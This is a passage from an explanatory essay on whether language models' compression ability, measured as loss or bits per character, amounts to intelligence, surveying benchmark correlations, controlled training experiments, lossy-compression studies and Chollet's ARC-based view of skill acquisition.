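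Finzi and colleagues think that inferring the moves forced this model to develop a richer representation of the board. A simpler possible explanation is that the better model had already trained on the format of the evaluation task, in which a model is given a board and must produce what follows it. The other model had only seen the board at the end. The puzzles consist of move sequences, so they gave no such advantage, and the models tied on them. Varying the format of the evaluation task could separate the two explanations.

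Either way, the model with the worse loss was more useful. Finzi and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean more structure always leads to better transfer. Their measure counts all the structure a model has extracted, even if that structure is irrelevant to the next task.

### The evidence from benchmarks

The best evidence for the thesis is that models that compress better also score higher on benchmarks. Among general-purpose models, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between bits per character and average score over 12 benchmarks. They tested models specialized in programming or mathematics only in those areas. A straight line predicted a general-purpose model's average score to within about 3 percentage points. The correlation was −0.95 for trivia questions alone and −0.89 for a broad test of academic knowledge. The models came from many organizations and differed in size,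 architecture and training data, and Huang and colleagues call the relationship a universal principle.

The study's results suggest some limits to the correlation between compression and test scores. The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the task, such as when scores on knowledge questions were compared with compression of computer code. Models also rank differently depending on what they compress, so there is no single ability to compress. The fit for mathematics excluded three Qwen models because they had probably seen test questions during training and scored better than their compression predicted. The study covered only well-trained base models, which have had no further training after pretraining.

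Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the test for programming with newer models. They found no clear correlation between compression and performance when they used the earlier study's benchmarks and the scores that developers had reported. This was partly because base models can often solve a task but don't give the answer in the required form. One model returned 136 empty answers on a single benchmark, but only one after brief training on fewer than 5,000 correctly formatted examples.

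After all the models had received this training, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the average score over many programming tasks and languages. In a logarithmic relationship like this, each equal reduction in bits per character multiplies the score by about the same factor, rather than adding the same number of points as it would on a straight line. Xuyang and colleagues report an error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the straight line. These errors are hard to compare because the first appears to be in units of the logarithm and the second in units of the score. The fit was worse for single tasks than for the average, and it was poor for the database language SQL. The researchers say the fit isn't yet accurate enough to calculate a model's ability from its compression.

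### What can a correlation across models show?

We would expect a correlation of −0.95 across public models if compression were intelligence, but also if the two merely had the same causes. A developer with more computing power, cleaner data and better engineers will usually produce a model with both a lower loss and higher scores. Most developers also train on similar collections of web text, so their models probably learn similar things in a similar order. In that case, loss measures how much of this shared sequence a model has learned. It would predict scores well even if many of the bits saved had nothing to do with the skills the benchmarks test.

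Experiments that change one thing at a time can distinguish these possibilities, and they don't support equating better compression with greater intelligence. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the training data changed the relationship between loss and performance. Stronger weight decay raised the loss of some models but improved their reasoning after fine-tuning. In the chess experiment, changing only the order of the data also changed how loss related to performance.

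Fine-tuning, the usual last stage of training a language model, is another counterexample. Huang and colleagues excluded fine-tuned models because they predict answers to requests rather than arbitrary text, so they are no longer general-purpose compressors. Developers accept this loss because fine-tuning makes the models more useful, and reinforcement learning can also improve their mathematics and programming. If intelligence were compression of text in general, we would often have to say that this training makes models less intelligent.

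### Forgetting the right things

One response is that the thesis concerns the wrong kind of compression. The compression discussed so far has been lossless, so a code has to preserve every detail, including typing errors. Conklin argues in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* that discarding detail is what makes generalization possible. A lossy format has to give similar representations to things that matter in the same way.

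In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on the internal representations of language models. They estimated how much these representations reveal about the text a model has just read and how much they reveal about the text that comes next. They then divided the second quantity by the first to score how efficiently the model compresses. A score of 1 means that the model keeps only the information about its input that helps predict the output. To make the calculation feasible, they looked at no more than four tokens of context at a time.

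During training, OLMo 2 7B's representations first gained information about the upcoming text. Later, as the loss levelled off, they lost information about the input and moved closer to a score of 1. A model with 1 billion parameters went through the first phase but made no lasting progress in the second.

The researchers then compared 47 open models on six benchmarks.

| Property of the model's representations | Correlation with average benchmark score |
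|---|---|
| Information about the coming text | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Information about the text just read | −0.38 |
| Compression efficiency (the first divided by the second) | 0.52 |
| Information about which answers people prefer | 0.76 |

Models that discard more of what they don't need tend to perform better, which supports the idea that forgetting is part of learning. But a correlation of 0.52 is moderate, and efficiency didn't predict how well models follow instructions. The best predictor was instead how much information about human preferences a model had kept. Conklin and colleagues conclude that it matters what information survives compression as well as how efficient the compression is.

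Nor does lossy compression always lead to abstraction, since Llama 3.1 70B forgot most books but kept *1984* nearly word for word.

*Why We Care About Understanding* raises a similar problem for the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's claim that "comprehension is compression". Kepler's laws compress centuries of planetary observations, and a stenographer's shorthand compresses a speech. Both exploit real regularities and work on new material. But Kepler's laws help us understand why the planets appear where they do, while shorthand only abbreviates what somebody said, and the number of bits each one saves doesn't explain this difference.

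### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, Chollet's formula is the average over many tasks of

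(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require little knowledge and to differ enough that practicing some helps little with the rest.

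If intelligence means learning efficiently, final loss does not measure it. If one network learns to add from 100 sums and another needs a million, they can end up with the same loss on new sums, even though the second needed ten thousand times as many examples.

Defenders of compression can reasonably reply that we should measure the whole loss curve, as Rae proposed. If each answer a network can't yet predict takes 11 bits, the first network's prequential code uses about 1,100 bits for answers and the second's uses about 11 million. The code's length measures experience directly, and adding the length of the learner's initial program would account for prior knowledge too. Chollet's formula also uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure knowledge and experience, so the two sides disagree more about what to measure than about the units.

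A second reply is to solve the puzzles by compression. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* uses a small neural network to approximate the best possible compression of a puzzle. The network is trained only on the puzzle being solved, to find a short description of the example grids that also fills in the missing answer. It solved 20% of the puzzles in the evaluation set of the first version of ARC. That score is low, but it can't have come from stored answers, because the network had no other puzzles to learn from. Some of it came from knowledge about grids that the designers built into the network, such as the fact that a rule usually still holds if the colors are swapped.

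Neither reply covers the difficulty of generalizing. A code length measures how compactly a learner encodes particular data, not how ready it is for different data. The best compression of past data is not always the best preparation for new data. In Feldman's theory, for example, memorizing rare examples helps on new data, although the shortest code leaves them out of the model.

Compression also doesn't measure how well a system chooses what to do, as a scientist does when deciding which experiment to run, because a language model under test only predicts the text it receives. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) notes that earlier work measured only the bare model, and tries to extend the measure to whole agentic systems, which act on a task. That may make compression more useful for evaluating such systems, but it would still have to be tested against what they achieve, which is what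 Legg and Hutter's definition measures.

### A weaker thesis

Compression helps produce intelligence and is a good indicator of it under certain conditions, but the two are not the same. A network too small to store its training text can lower its loss most by learning what it can reuse. This includes grammar, common facts, and methods of inference that work on problems the network has never seen. Among base models trained on similar text, a lower held-out loss is therefore good evidence of greater average ability on tasks that resemble that text.

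The thesis may not hold when models differ in their training data, the order of that data or their later training. A developer who changes any of these has to test the models' abilities directly, because the model with the higher loss may be more capable.
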